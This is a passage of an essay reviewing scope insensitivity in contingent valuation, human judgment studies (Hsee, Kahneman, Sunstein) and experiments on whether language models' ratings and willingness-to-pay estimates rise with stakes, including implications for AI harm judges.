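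In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) found only three studies whose results allowed a judgement about the size of the response. They judged the response inadequate in two of them. The third, a survey by David Chapman and colleagues about pollution in Oklahoma's Illinois River and Tenkiller Lake, had passed the ordinary scope test, but Desvousges, Mathews and Train argued that the response was too small and that diminishing value and substitutes couldn't explain why.

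Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that their critics had misread the survey's scenarios. They argued that a correct reading puts their study among the great majority, to which the criteria can't be applied. If they are right, only the two studies with inadequate responses remain, too few to condemn a method that researchers have used thousands of times.

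Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran their own adding-up test. They adapted the Oklahoma survey for the internet and asked separate groups about the whole clean-up and each of four parts. In 2015 they reported that the answers failed the test. Whitehead published a critique in 2020, and they replied that it contained 12 mistakes. In 2024 he admitted one and disputed the rest.

He admitted to a common mistake: treating two estimates as compatible because their 95% confidence intervals overlapped. Suppose one group offers $100 on average and another $130, each with an interval of about $20 either way. The intervals overlap between $110 and $120, but the difference is still significant because its own interval, about $2 to $58, excludes zero.

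Whitehead then recalculated the interval for the whole clean-up with a method that doesn't assume it is symmetric. He estimated the whole at $434, with an interval from $234 to $2,062. The parts added up to $1,114, which lies inside the interval, so the data don't show a failure, but the interval is too wide to establish that the parts add up to the whole. In another version of the test, the parts totaled $4,904, about 24 times the figure for the whole, and this still fell inside that version's interval.

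Whitehead concludes that the data are too poor to support any test. The groups averaged 196 people, spread over six prices, which left about 33 answers per price. The two Oklahoma samples had 182 and 91 people. In one of the internet groups, after the researchers weighted the sample, people were more likely to say yes as the price went up. The statistical method that Desvousges, Mathews and Train used merges neighbouring prices until that pattern disappears, and for this group it produced a plausible-looking estimate of $112.

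Whitehead also suspects that respondents who valued one part were not properly told about the others, the same problem as with the two lakes. Desvousges, Mathews and Train say that their survey did tell them. Whitehead asked twice for the questionnaire and never received it, so outsiders can't check this. BP funded the study after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and Whitehead had worked for the state of Florida on its damage claim.

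The test is sound in principle, but an earlier draft of Whitehead's 2016 article points to its practical weaknesses. Respondents have to imagine that part of a programme is already in place, and the extra groups make the survey more expensive.

### Which reasons for a weak response hold up?

Economists say a good has diminishing marginal value when each extra unit adds less than the one before, as with the hectares of panda habitat. Rollins and Lyke used this idea in *The Case for Diminishing Marginal Existence Values* to reconcile much of the dispute over scope.

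This explanation fits the bird study less well than it seems to. At $80 for the first 2,000 birds, each bird is worth 4 cents to a household. Each of the other 198,000 would have to be worth about a thousandth of that. Yet the questionnaire put the flyway's population at 8.5 million. If people care how many birds are alive, both programmes add a thin slice to a very large population, and even a curve that flattens quickly is almost straight over so short a distance. For example, if the value of a population rises with its logarithm, saving 200,000 birds is worth

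ln(8.7/8.5) / ln(8.502/8.5) ≈ 99

times as much as saving 2,000. Diminishing value can produce the flat result only if the thing that loses value is the act of rescue, and that is hard to distinguish from warm glow.

Budget limits are a better explanation. Kahneman and Knetsch dismissed them because typical offers are "far too small to be severely restrained by wealth". The economists Randall and Hoehn answer that much of a household's spending is fixed in the short run, so only a fraction of its income is free for something new. Whitehead suspects that respondents have a separate budget for environmental causes in mind. A family with $100 a year for such causes might offer $80 for 2,000 birds and have only $20 left to offer for more birds. Its answers would be reasonable, but they would measure the family's budget rather than the value of the birds.

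Substitutes can also flatten the response, since a second clean lake adds little if it is much like the first. Amiran and Hagen instead examine how the environmental good relates to the things people buy. Offers should always rise with scope if people would give up nearly all their purchases for enough of the environmental good, but they can be flat if the two are useful only together. For example, a family that can afford one fishing trip a year gains nothing from a second clean lake. This may explain flat offers from anglers, but not from the Atlanta shoppers who were paying to protect birds they would never see.

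When scale means duration, discounting is another reason for a valuation to rise less than proportionally. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a harm that lasts 45 years is only 2.3 times as bad as one that lasts 10 years, because later years count for less. The elasticity is then about 0.55, even for someone who values every year consistently.

People may also not want more of the good. *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) surveyed 617 property owners in northern Wisconsin about four issues. It measured attitudes by post and then asked about payment by telephone. In the first call, each person valued either the smaller or the larger version of each good.

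| Good | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping lakes clean | One chain of lakes: $107 | All lakes in two counties: $260 |
| Ending spearfishing | One chain of lakes: $47 | All lakes in two counties: $102 |
| More wolves | 300 wolves: $42 | 800 wolves: $40 |
| Protecting biodiversity | Two counties: $173 | All of northern Wisconsin: $125 |

People's attitudes mostly matched the amounts they offered. On average, they liked the idea of 300 wolves better than 800 and had thought more about it. One respondent, who offered $500 for 300 wolves and $100 for 800, explained that the larger number would turn the public against wolves. Another offered more for the one chain of lakes than for all the lakes because, as a property owner, they had a personal stake in that chain. Such answers fail a scope test but aren't confused, and an elasticity alone wouldn't show the reasons for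 them.

In a second call two weeks later, the researchers asked each person about the versions they hadn't yet valued. The average offer for clean lakes more than doubled between the smaller and larger versions, but only 41% of people offered more for all the lakes than for the one chain. For spearfishing, about one in five offered more for the larger version. Average offers can therefore pass a scope test even when most people don't offer more for the larger version.

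The lakes also show that an elasticity depends on the unit of scope. The chain has four lakes and the two counties have more than 2,300, so the elasticity is about 0.14 if each lake counts as one unit. It would be different if scope were measured by area or shoreline.

### When the good is lives saved

Most of these reasons don't apply when the stakes are human lives. One clean lake can substitute for another, but one patient's survival doesn't make up for another's death. The thousandth patient who dies from a wrong dose loses as much as the first. If each life counts equally, total harm is proportional to the number of deaths, so a measure of harm should have an elasticity of 1.

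This applies to harm but not to payment. A household that would pay $80 a year to prevent one death can't pay $80,000 to prevent 1,000, so limited budgets are a good reason for willingness to pay to rise slowly. They don't justify the same pattern in an AI judge's harm ratings, because a higher rating doesn't use up a budget. Doubts about the stated numbers do apply to a judge, since its rating may allow for the chance that the hospital's pharmacist will catch the error.

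Other people reject the simple sum. If 1,000 people from one small town die, the community may not survive, so the loss may be more than 1,000 times as bad as one death. That would put the elasticity above 1. Others deny that separate people's losses combine into a total, because nobody suffers the total. Someone with this view might toss a coin to decide whether to rescue one person or five, so that everyone has an equal chance.

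Even this last view doesn't justify a flat answer in the dose case. If the 1,000 patients include the original one, the larger mistake puts another 999 people at risk and makes nobody better off. Even someone who refuses to add up losses should therefore judge it worse, and the views differ only on how much worse.

### What a score out of ten can show

Money has a true zero, equal units and no fixed upper limit. A score from 1 to 10 has a ceiling, and this limits the elasticity it can express. When the number of patients rises from one to 1,000, the largest possible elasticity is

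ln(10/1) / ln(1,000/1) ≈ 0.33,

and only a judge that gives the lowest score to the first case and the highest to the second can reach it. A judge that rates the harm at 3 for one patient and 10 for 1,000 has an elasticity of 0.17. It misses the 0.2 threshold even though no higher score was available.

The elasticity also depends on where the scale starts. Suppose a judge grading from 1 to 10 gives 3 for one patient and 6 for 1,000, which is an elasticity of 0.10. If the same ten grades are numbered from 0 to 9, the scores become 2 and 5, and the elasticity rises to 0.13, although the judge has chosen the same grades. The problem is worse for an ordinary reward model, because its scores have no meaningful zero and can be negative. The elasticity can't be calculated from negative scores, since negative numbers have no real logarithm.

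Relabelling the grades doesn't change whether a rating rises or falls, as long as they stay in the same order. A tester can therefore check whether a harm rating rises with the number of patients, provided that the smaller case doesn't already score the maximum of 10. If it does, the larger case can't score higher, so a tie doesn't show whether the model is sensitive to scale.

To test whether scores rise in proportion to harm, the tester has to define what a point means. The instructions could define each extra point as ten times as much harm. On that scale, a rise from 3 for one patient to 6 for 1,000 patients would be exactly proportional. Even then, a judge that gives only whole numbers can give the same score to two cases that differ almost tenfold in harm.

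## Why do people notice scale more when cases are side by side?

Instructions that define each point on a rating scale give a judge something to compare a single case against. Survey respondents who see only one case usually have no such reference. The psychologist Christopher Hsee thinks this is why they so often ignore quantity until they see a second case.

Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 69 students to imagine wanting ice cream on a beach by Lake Michigan. One vendor served 8 ounces in a 10-ounce cup, which looked underfilled. Another heaped 7 ounces into a 5-ounce cup. Some students saw a drawing of one serving, others saw both, and all stated the most they would pay.

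| | 8 oz in a 10 oz cup | 7 oz in a 5 oz cup |
|---|---|---|
| Single evaluation | $1.66 | $2.26 |
| Joint evaluation | $1.85 | $1.56 |

Among students who saw only one serving of ice cream, those shown the smaller serving offered 36% more than those shown the larger one, while students who saw both offered more for the larger serving. This isn't a clean test of scope, because the servings also came in different cups. But cup size shouldn't matter to someone who wants ice cream, and it determined which serving got the higher offers when students saw only one.

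### Evaluability

Hsee had published an explanation two years earlier, in *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996). An attribute is hard to evaluate if people don't know whether a given value is good or bad. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see that a cup isn't full, so people who see only one serving judge it by how full the cup is. When they see both servings, they can compare the amounts, and the extra ounce is obvious.

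People can understand a number and still find it hard to evaluate. A traveller who knows what $50 is worth may not know whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Similarly, an AI judge that can correctly repeat "1,000 patients" may have no basis for judging whether that is a lot for a dosing error.

Hsee and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 294 students, who each rated one university applicant from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good). The applicant had scored between 1,100 and 1,400 on an exam the students had never heard of. All the students knew that higher scores were better, but they had different information about how other people had scored.

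| What the students knew | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students who had no reference information gave almost the same rating whatever the applicant's score, and none of the differences was significant. Students who knew the average mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it. Students who knew the range rated the best score more than five points higher than the worst, even though they too saw only one applicant. The nearly equal ratings in the first row therefore don't mean that students thought exam results were unimportant.

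The range used here was a strong hint, since some students could see from it that they were looking at the best or worst possible score. Hsee and colleagues expect a wider range to produce a weaker response. If exam scores ran from 0 to 10,000, for example, 1,100 and 1,400 would both look poor.

A stated range can also remove a preference reversal. In another of Hsee's experiments, 202 students priced two CD players. One had clearer sound (0.003% distortion against 0.01%) but held fewer discs (5 against 20). Students offered more for the clearer player in joint evaluation ($228 against $204), but more for the one that held more discs in single evaluation ($256 against $212). When Hsee told other students that distortion in most players ran from 0.002% to 0.012%, they offered more for the clearer player even in single evaluation ($222 against $177).

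Hsee and colleagues apply the same idea to the Atlanta bird study, saying that respondents had no information for judging the number of deaths. Respondents did have the flyway percentages, but those may have been worse than no reference.

Proportions are often easier to evaluate than totals. Hsee and colleagues imagine one programme that saves 20% of a forest's 50,000 endangered birds and another that saves 80% of 5,000. The first saves 10,000 birds and the second 4,000, but the researchers expect the second to get more support when each person sees only one programme, because 80% sounds like a lot. In research they cite, people gave more support to saving a fixed number of human lives when fewer people were at risk.

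Hsee and Jiao Zhang later extended the hypothesis in *General Evaluability Theory*, which aims to specify when people respond to differences in something they care about. The theory has three factors: whether people see one case or several, how much they know about the attribute, and whether they have an inborn sense of it. People have an inborn sense of when a room is too cold, for example, but they have to learn what counts as a high exam score. Comparison should therefore help most with unfamiliar quantities that people have no inborn sense of, such as the number of strangers harmed by an error.

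### Prototypes and feelings

Kahneman attributed the same flat answers to what people picture. When they hear that 2,000 birds are dying, they imagine one exhausted bird covered in oil, and their reaction to that image determines how much they offer. The image is the same for 200,000 birds. He called this judgement by prototype, because people judge a group by a typical member. If n patients each suffer a harm h, the total is n × h, but someone who judges by prototype responds only to h.

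A third account is that people's sensitivity to scale depends on whether they value things by feeling or by calculation. In *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), Hsee and Rottenstreich found that people who relied on feeling responded to the difference between nothing and something but barely to further increases, while people who calculated responded more evenly to each increase. On this account, an AI judge that relied on something like feeling might rate harm to one patient as much worse than harm to none, but harm to 1,000 patients as only slightly worse than harm to one.

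These explanations can all be true at once. *When is more better* (2005) lists reliance on feeling, low evaluability and single evaluation as three sources of insensitivity. But the explanations make different predictions about what would make a single answer follow the number more closely.

| Change to a question about one case | Evaluability | Prototype | Feeling or calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
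| State the smallest and largest numbers that occur | Number matters more | Little change, because the typical victim is the same | Little change, unless people start to calculate |
| Add many victims with milder injuries | Little change, if the total is hard to evaluate | Rating may fall, because the typical victim is less badly hurt | Little change |
| Replace a vivid description with plain figures | Little change | Number may matter more as the image fades | Number matters more |

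The exam and CD player experiments support the first prediction for evaluability, but they are a weak test of the other two accounts because an exam score or a distortion figure hardly brings an image or a strong feeling to mind.

An experiment with crockery is closer to the second row. Hsee asked students to price either a set of 24 intact pieces or a set with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and nine broken ones. When students saw only one of the sets, they offered more for the smaller one. We would expect this if people judged a set by its typical piece. The result fits equally well with Hsee's own explanation, which is that students can easily recognise a set with broken pieces as bad, but few know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot.

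### How long it lasts

Evidence about duration supports the prototype account better. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people short film clips. Some were pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and some were horrible, such as an amputation. Each of the 12 test clips had a long version and a short version about a third as long. Viewers moved a slider to report how they felt from second to second. After each clip they marked their overall pleasure or displeasure on a line, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100.

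| | Average length | Average overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, short | 36.5 seconds | 49.7 |
| Pleasant, long | 110.5 seconds | 52.9 |
| Unpleasant, short | 28.8 seconds | 55.2 |
| Unpleasant, long | 84.2 seconds | 65.3 |

The long versions of the unpleasant clips lasted almost three times as long as the short ones, but viewers' ratings of displeasure were only 18% higher. The rise in ratings for pleasant clips was not significant, and viewers rated the long versions of two of them, a puppy and waves on a beach, lower than the short ones. The rating line was too short for ratings to triple, but ratings of the long unpleasant clips were still far from the top. Viewers also noticed the difference in length, estimating on average that the long versions lasted twice as long as the short ones.

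Fredrickson and Kahneman compare two ways in which people might judge an experience. If u(t) is how bad a person feels at time t, the total over an episode of length T is

U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt.

An hour of constant pain is then twice as bad as half an hour. Alternatively, people may remember a few snapshots, mainly the worst moment and the last one, and average them:

V = (u at its worst + u at the end) / 2.

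With constant pain, V is the same however long the pain lasts. A longer episode can even seem better than a shorter one if the pain eases at the end. In an earlier study by Carol Varey and Kahneman, people read another person's reports of discomfort, taken every five minutes on a scale from 0 to 10. They judged the series 2, 5, 8 to be worse than 2, 5, 8, 4. The second series adds five minutes of discomfort, so its sum is 19 instead of 15, but the average of its worst and last moments is 6 instead of 8.

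In the film experiment, the worst and last moments seemed to account for the whole effect of length. People felt worse as the unpleasant clips went on, but after controlling for how they felt at those two moments, the average correlation between length and overall displeasure was –0.02. Fredrickson and Kahneman urge caution about this figure because a longer clip has more chances to produce a terrible moment, so controlling for the worst moment also removes part of the effect of length.

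The viewers may also have thought the question was about how intense the displeasure was, in which case length shouldn't matter much. A second experiment reduces this concern. In it, 96 students ranked unpleasant clips for a videotape meant to upset its audience as little as possible, so the total displeasure mattered. Clip length had a modest effect on the rankings of students who knew about the task beforehand, and about half as large an effect for students who ranked the clips from memory without having expected to.

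These results are hard to explain with the evaluability account. People know how long a minute is, and each viewer saw both long and short clips, yet length still had little effect. However, no viewer saw both versions of the same clip, and the difference between watching a penguin and watching an amputation may have masked the effect of watching for 90 seconds rather than 30. A more direct test would show both versions of one clip to the same person.

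### Shared outrage, private dollars

Single evaluation can also lead people to set very different amounts of money in identical cases. American juries can make a wrongdoer pay punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's loss. According to *Punitive Damages*, a book on how juries decide, two Alabama juries heard identical cases against the carmaker BMW before the same judge. One awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none.

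Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, looked for the cause of such differences with 899 Texans eligible for jury service. Exxon funded this study too. Participants read about customers who had sued a company over an injury. The researchers collected ratings of outrage and deserved punishment, as well as dollar awards, and combined individual answers into simulated juries. Rich and poor, black and white, and old and young juries ranked the cases in much the same order of outrage and punishment, but their dollar awards varied enormously. Looking back in *The outrage heuristic* (2024), Sunstein writes that a group that rated a company's conduct 4 out of 6 might award $500,000, $2 million or $10 million.

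The researchers blame the dollar scale, which has no upper limit and no agreed reference unit, or "modulus". People have the same trouble when they rate the brightness of lights with any number they like. One person may rate a light 10 and another may rate the same light 200, but their ratings agree much better when they start from a shared example.

A simple model shows what this does to comparisons. Suppose everyone agrees on the seriousness m of each case, but each juror multiplies it by a private factor k to get dollars. Juror i's award in case j is then

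Dᵢⱼ = kᵢ × mⱼ.

If one juror values both cases, k cancels and the ratio of the two awards is m₂/m₁. If different jurors value them, the ratio is (k₂/k₁) × (m₂/m₁), and the difference between jurors can easily hide the difference between cases. Joint evaluation can therefore make a response to scale easier to see even if it doesn't change how serious anyone thinks the cases are. In a large survey with random assignment, the jurors' private factors (k) even out between groups, so they make a response harder to detect but don't make it smaller.

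The Texans' awards were mainly erratic, which is a different fault from being insensitive. The technical report on the study, *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), found that the harm to the victim and the size of the company strongly affected the amounts.

A bounded scale reduces the disagreement, but people who see a case on its own tend to place it near the middle of the scale. This makes the ratings of serious and minor cases more similar, although Sunstein and colleagues consider the effect far less important than the confusion over dollars.

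Economists argue that penalties should be higher when wrongdoers are less likely to be caught. For example, if only half of the victims receive compensation, the total payment should double to deter the wrongdoing. In later experiments, Sunstein and his co-workers gave different people the same case with different chances of detection, and the awards didn't change. They also asked people directly about officials who adjusted penalties in this way, and a strong majority disapproved. The awards therefore seem to reflect what people think punishment is for, so comparing cases wouldn't necessarily change them.

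### Which answer to trust

The ice cream prices are good evidence for joint evaluation, since a higher price for less ice cream looks like a mistake that the comparison corrects. Hsee and colleagues also cite a study in which people recalled one decision that had turned out well and one that had turned out badly. The two decisions differed most clearly in whether people had considered an alternative. This is weaker evidence, because people who know how a decision turned out may misremember how they made it.

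Judging cases one at a time is particularly misleading when they belong to different categories. In a study by Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and Schkade, people who saw one problem at a time considered cyanide fishing on Asian coral reefs more important than multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, among the elderly. People who saw both considered the cancer more important. Hsee and colleagues suggest that people who see only one problem compare it with others of its kind, and that cyanide fishing ranks high among environmental problems while myeloma ranks low among diseases. Sunstein similarly argues that outrage may lead people to produce a pattern of punishments they would reject if they saw the punishments together.

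Joint evaluation can also exaggerate small differences. Hsee and colleagues describe a shopper who compares two pairs of loudspeakers and buys the uglier pair because it sounds slightly better. At home the shopper has nothing to compare the sound with, so they no longer notice the improvement, but they see the ugly speakers every day. Hsee and Zhang (2004) call this tendency distinction bias.

How far this objection applies to harm depends on what differs between the cases. A judge that compares 40 minutes of nausea with 45 may penalise a difference that no patient would notice. But if one case harms one patient and the other harms 1,000, the additional 999 people are harmed whether or not anyone compares the cases, so a judge that responds to them only in joint evaluation isn't exaggerating the difference.

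Another objection, raised by Kahneman, is that respondents who see several sizes may infer that their answers should differ. Hsee's theory makes this more worrying, because it holds that people in joint evaluation need to know only which direction is better. Someone who knows nothing about a business school's entrance test can still rate an applicant with 610 points above one with 590. Rising answers in an internal scope test may therefore show only that people know more is better, not how much better they think it is. Stating a range doesn't fully avoid the problem, because a shopper who reads about the usual range of distortion may conclude that the researcher cares about distortion.

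Whoever chooses the comparison can also influence the result. Hsee advises manufacturers to seek a side-by-side comparison if their product is better on something buyers find hard to evaluate, and to avoid one if its advantage is already obvious. A dosing error that affects 1,000 patients will look large next to one that affects a single patient and small next to one that affects a million.

The order in which people rank cases in joint evaluation is therefore easier to trust than the size of the gaps between their ratings. But that order may not predict how they respond when they see one case at a time. Hsee and colleagues cite Eldar Shafir's argument that people write policies by comparing scenarios and then apply them to events that come up one at a time. An AI judge that scores one answer per prompt also evaluates cases one at a time, even if its developers chose its instructions by comparing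 cases.

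## Do language models' ratings and prices rise with stakes across separate prompts?

An early informal test used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The tester described a company with a problem that made each affected employee lose one day of work a week, then asked what percentage of revenue the company might reasonably spend on a solution. The tester changed only the share of staff affected and put each version in a separate chat. The suggested spending stopped rising once the problem affected more than 25% of staff.

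Letting the model reason before answering didn't fix this. The model also gave almost identical answers when the problem stopped the affected employees from working at all, so it barely responded to the size of each person's loss. But when the tester asked about all the sizes in one chat, from smallest to largest, the suggested spending kept rising.

The test was quick and rough. A company can also have good reasons not to spend in proportion to the number of people affected, since one repair may fix the problem for everyone. But the answers resemble those of Hsee's students, who noticed quantity mainly when they could compare. Better-controlled studies have since found a similar pattern in newer models.

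### One sum of money per prompt

The cleanest evidence comes from Marks and Vollberg, whose rating task varied nothing but a sum of money. Each prompt gave the model a 50% chance of winning or losing the sum, and the model could rate the outcome from –50 to +50. The researchers ran the task 30 times on each of nine chat models, with 80 separate prompts per run. They then fitted a curve to each model's ratings:

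rating = β × (amount in pounds)^ρ,

with a minus sign for losses. The scale factor β is the strength of the rating for £1. The exponent ρ is the elasticity.

All the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. The largest sum, £12, is 60 times the smallest, £0.20, and the table shows how much stronger the rating for £12 is than the rating for £0.20 on the fitted curve.

| Model | Exponent for gains | Exponent for losses | £12 gain compared with £0.20 | £12 loss compared with £0.20 |
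|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.1 times | 1.7 times |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.8 times | 4.2 times |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 2.3 times | 2.0 times |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 2.5 times | 4.5 times |
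| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 3.4 times | 3.0 times |

The upper limit of the scale explains some of this, because GPT-4o mini rated a £1 win at about 48 out of 50, which left almost no room for a higher rating. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's fitted ratings for wins rose only from about 24 for £0.20 to 27 for £12, even though the scale left plenty of room for higher ratings. GPT-4o mini's ratings for losses were flat at around –30, also far from the end of the scale.

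Five of the nine models could use the amounts when a decision depended on them, so the flat ratings don't mean that the models failed to read them. In a second task, each prompt offered a choice between a gamble and a sure sum. These five models took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials where it was worth more on average, and on at most 10% of those where it was worth less. GPT-4o mini did much worse, taking the gamble on 54% of the trials where it was worth less.

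It is harder to say how steep the ratings should have been. Few people would expect a £12 win to feel 60 times as good as finding 20p. Marks and Vollberg compare their results with the standard human exponent of about 0.88, which would make the larger win 37 times as good, but that exponent comes from people's choices, not from ratings of feelings. The models' curves are flatter than those in any usual account of how people value small sums, although the gap would probably be smaller against human ratings.

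In the researchers' earlier data, the exponent was about 0.07 for one base model, Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained to continue text but not to act as an assistant. Assistant training therefore can't be the only cause of the flat ratings, though the earlier prompts were worded slightly differently and the provider withdrew the model before the researchers could test it again.

Eight of the nine models rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway down the negative side. A test that varies only benefits may therefore be weak evidence of how a model would score harms.

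### When earlier ratings or other sums are in view

Marks and Vollberg also tested two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano, on the other two versions of the task. Earlier answers stayed in view in the "memory" condition, and all the sums appeared in one list in the "joint" condition.

| Exponent | One sum per prompt | Earlier answers in view | All sums in one list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, gains | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
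| Kimi K2.5, losses | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 nano, gains | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5 nano, losses | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.98 |

When the same model rates the same sums of money, a sixtyfold increase makes the rating 60^0.18 ≈ 2 times as strong with a typical single-prompt exponent of 0.18, and 60^0.96 ≈ 51 times as strong with an exponent of 0.96.

Kimi K2.5's fitted ratings for gains spread out in both directions when the model can compare sums. With one sum per prompt, a £0.20 win scores about 13 and a £12 win about 30. The scores are about 4 and 44 when the model can see its earlier answers, and about 1 and 50 in the full list. The largest sum in the list gets the highest possible rating, as we would expect if the model stretched its answers over the available scale.

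GPT-5 nano's ratings also became nearly proportional to the sum, but moved in the other direction. Its fitted rating for a £12 win fell from about 40 in a separate prompt to about 18 in the list. Rating the sums together therefore made both models more consistent across sums, but didn't bring them closer to agreeing on a rating for any particular sum.

A model could also produce a straight line by copying each amount into its answer, so that a £5 win scores 5. The researchers checked for this and other faults, and flagged more than a negligible number of answers only in GPT-5 nano's joint ratings. Removing the flagged answers didn't change the conclusions.

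The joint condition also changed the format, and having to return a numbered list in a single response might itself have encouraged the model to spread out its ratings. The memory condition kept the original format of one rating per prompt, so its higher exponents are better evidence that comparison raised them. But those exponents are averages of very different runs, including some where ratings rose in a straight line and others where they hardly rose at all.

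A second version of the task described changes in a share price, from 0.2% to 12%, and the exponents for the three formats ranked in the same order. They were 0.26 to 0.43 with one change per prompt, 0.52 to 0.68 with earlier answers in view, and 0.98 to 0.99 with the changes in a list.

These results show that a language model's ratings can barely change with the stakes across separate prompts, yet be nearly proportional to them in a list. They don't show how far this extends to serious harm, because the sums were tiny, the ratings were of the models' own supposed feelings, and the number of people never changed. A model might rate £0.20 and £12 as equally trivial but still rate 60 deaths as worse than one.

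### Votes on cleaner water

Prices don't have the same ceiling as ratings, and Alexander and Kling tested whether models' prices change with the amount of a public good. They used the text of a survey that Vossler and colleagues had given to households in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. The survey grades water from Level 1 (its natural state) to Level 6 (extremely degraded). In each prompt, a model advised a family of four on whether to vote for one clean-up policy that would require them to pay a specified tax each year for five years.

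The researchers combined three kinds of improvement with three areas. A policy could raise all the water by one level, bring everything up to at least Level 3, or bring everything up to at least Level 2. It could cover the family's own watershed, a distant watershed of the same size, or a whole region about 25 times larger that included the family's home. With ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000, three household incomes, ten repeats and six models, this came to

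3 × 3 × 10 × 3 × 10 × 6 = 16,200 votes.

The main measure of willingness to pay was the lowest tax at which a model voted yes less than half the time. Alexander and Kling used it to check five predictions.

| What changes | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Yes votes fall as the tax rises | Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o respond for the distant watershed but hardly at all for the family's own |
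| Quality | Reaching Level 2 is worth at least as much as reaching only Level 3 | One failure, by Haiku, small enough to be chance |
| Distance | The distant watershed is worth less than the family's own | Holds in all 33 comparisons that could be scored |
| Area | The whole region is worth at least as much as the watershed inside it | Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra always pass. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o fail five of eight comparisons |
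| Income | Richer families should pay at least as much | Holds in all 69 comparisons that could be scored |

The first row limits what we can learn from the others. At an income of $75,000, Haiku voted yes in all 600 votes on the two watersheds, even when the tax was $3,000 a year. GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. If a model accepts every price, we can't measure its willingness to pay, so comparing a small clean-up with a large one can't show that it is insensitive to scale.

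Haiku did state finite prices when asked for the highest tax that a family with an income of $100,000 should accept. Its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 a year, depending on the policy. Haiku may therefore have voted yes every time because it tends to agree to worthy proposals. The order of the options could also matter, since every prompt listed "No" first and the researchers haven't yet tried the reverse.

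### How a price can pass the test and barely move

The two newest models, Sonnet 5 and Terra, passed every test that could be scored. The tests check only the direction of a change, but we can calculate its size from a second set of estimates, based on a curve fitted to the votes. The next table gives the annual amounts for a family with an income of $75,000, first for its own watershed and then for the whole region, with the elasticity in brackets.

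| | Up one level | At least Level 2 | At least Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 to $1,463 (0.07) | $1,808 to $1,753 (–0.01) | $1,220 to $1,058 (–0.04) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 to $2,066 (0.07) | $3,156 to $3,156 (0.00) | $1,184 to $1,747 (0.12) |
| Human average | $316 to $300 (–0.02) | $492 to $463 (–0.02) | $217 to $207 (–0.01) |

For the one-level improvement, Sonnet 5's elasticity is

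ln(1,463/1,155) / ln(25) ≈ 0.07.

An area 25 times larger raises the price by 27%. This rise is uncertain, because the $308 difference is only about twice its standard error. Terra's rise for reaching Level 3 is the clearest in the table, but at 48% it is still far smaller than the increase in area. Terra's two estimates of $3,156 are above the highest tax offered, so we can learn little from them about whether area mattered.

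The human averages are nearly flat, and slightly lower for the region. Alexander and Kling caution that this comparison is approximate because respondents' own watersheds varied in size. Still, the models do no worse than people here, and Terra may do a little better.

Sonnet 5 passed the area test even though two of its three fitted prices fell as the area grew. Neither fall was statistically significant, and they could leave the main measure unchanged because it moved only in steps between the ten tax levels. A tie also counts as a pass, as it does in scope tests on people.

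A model could pass the tests with a simple rule of thumb. Suppose it recommends paying up to 1.5% of income for any clean-up that includes the family's home, and up to 0.6% for any other. For an income of $75,000, it would recommend up to $1,125 for the family's own watershed and $450 for the distant one, close to Sonnet 5's figures of $1,155 and $462. Its answers would respond to tax, distance and income, and ties would be enough to pass the quality and area tests, even though the rule never uses the area of the clean-up or the amount of improvement. Alexander and Kling also say that their tests can't distinguish a rule of this kind from actually weighing the policy.

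Sonnet 5 responds to more than this rule. It offers 48% more for reaching Level 2 than Level 3 in the family's own watershed. But area affects its offers very little. The model would pay $462 for one distant watershed, but only $308 more to extend the local clean-up to an area 25 times larger. Limited budgets and a preference for nearby water can justify a weak response to area, but it is odd that adding a whole region raises the offer by less than the model would pay for one distant watershed alone.

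Household income affected these prices much more than the area of clean water did. Between incomes of $35,000 and $75,000, the two newest models' income elasticities were between 1.0 and 2.2, whereas surveys of people usually find values well below 1.

When Alexander and Kling asked for a maximum tax, letting the model reason before answering also raised the figures, by a factor of 2.8 for Haiku and 2.3 for GPT-4o. These are different models from Sonnet 5 and Terra, but the effect is large enough that a tester who let the model reason in only one of two prompts could produce a larger difference than the 25-fold increase in area did.

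### Minutes, kilometres and hotel floors

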